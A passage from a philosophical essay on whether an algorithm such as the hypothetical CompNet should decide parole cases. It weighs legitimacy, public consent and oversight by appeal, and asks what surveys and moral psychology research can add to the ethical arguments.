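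But the numbers alone don't justify installing CompNet without anybody's consent. A legislature could authorise it after public debate, and an independent body could hear appeals. Or the committee could keep the final decision but have to reconsider every case in which CompNet would have released the prisoner. These arrangements would meet much of Danaher's concern about participation while catching some of the committee's mistakes.

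The argument from legitimacy applies mainly to decisions that public institutions impose on people, such as parole, taxes and benefits. It has little bearing on a robot lifeguard or a patient who freely chooses a computer's advice. A more capable machine might be harder to understand, which would strengthen the objection that its decisions are opaque. That objection would be much weaker if the machine could explain its reasoning truthfully and people could challenge its decisions, but someone with the authority to appoint it would still have to do so.

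### What surveys can contribute

Sparrow objects to treating ethics as whatever most people believe, citing the history of slavery to show that majorities can be badly wrong. The low ratings that Bigman and Gray's participants gave CompNet therefore can't establish that using it would be wrong. Nor could a later survey establish that using it would be acceptable by finding that people had got used to machines.

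Surveys are more useful for checking what philosophers assume about their readers. Sparrow hopes that most readers will find Adam shallow for using the app, and Gogoshin thinks that few will criticise him for accepting Hal's help. An experimenter could give each story to a different group, then change one detail at a time to see whether the reaction depends on how well the machine knows Adam or on how hard he thinks about his choice. If most people saw nothing wrong in either story, Sparrow would need an argument that relied less on shared intuition.

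Psychology can also suggest where an intuition comes from. An essay by psychologists, published by the Oxford Martin School, describes nine experiments with more than 2,400 participants. Participants generally placed more trust in people who refused to sacrifice one person to save several than in people who would do it. But they trusted people who found the choice difficult just as much as those who refused. Hesitation may be a useful sign of a friend's character, one that a computer doesn't give.

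If people are uneasy about CompNet because they are looking for evidence that it would be a good friend, their unease may be a poor guide to whether it should decide parole cases. The psychologists themselves suggest that the problem may lie in human psychology and not in the machines. This wouldn't refute the philosophical arguments, since people can have a sound reason for a belief they first acquired in some other way. But the unease would give those arguments little support.

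Opinions matter more directly to legitimacy. If political authority depends partly on whether people can accept a procedure, evidence about what they accept is relevant, although answering a survey isn't the same as consenting to be governed. It also matters whose opinions researchers collect. Bigman and Gray recruited members of the public to rate CompNet, but the people with the most at stake in a parole decision are prisoners, their victims and the neighbours of those released.
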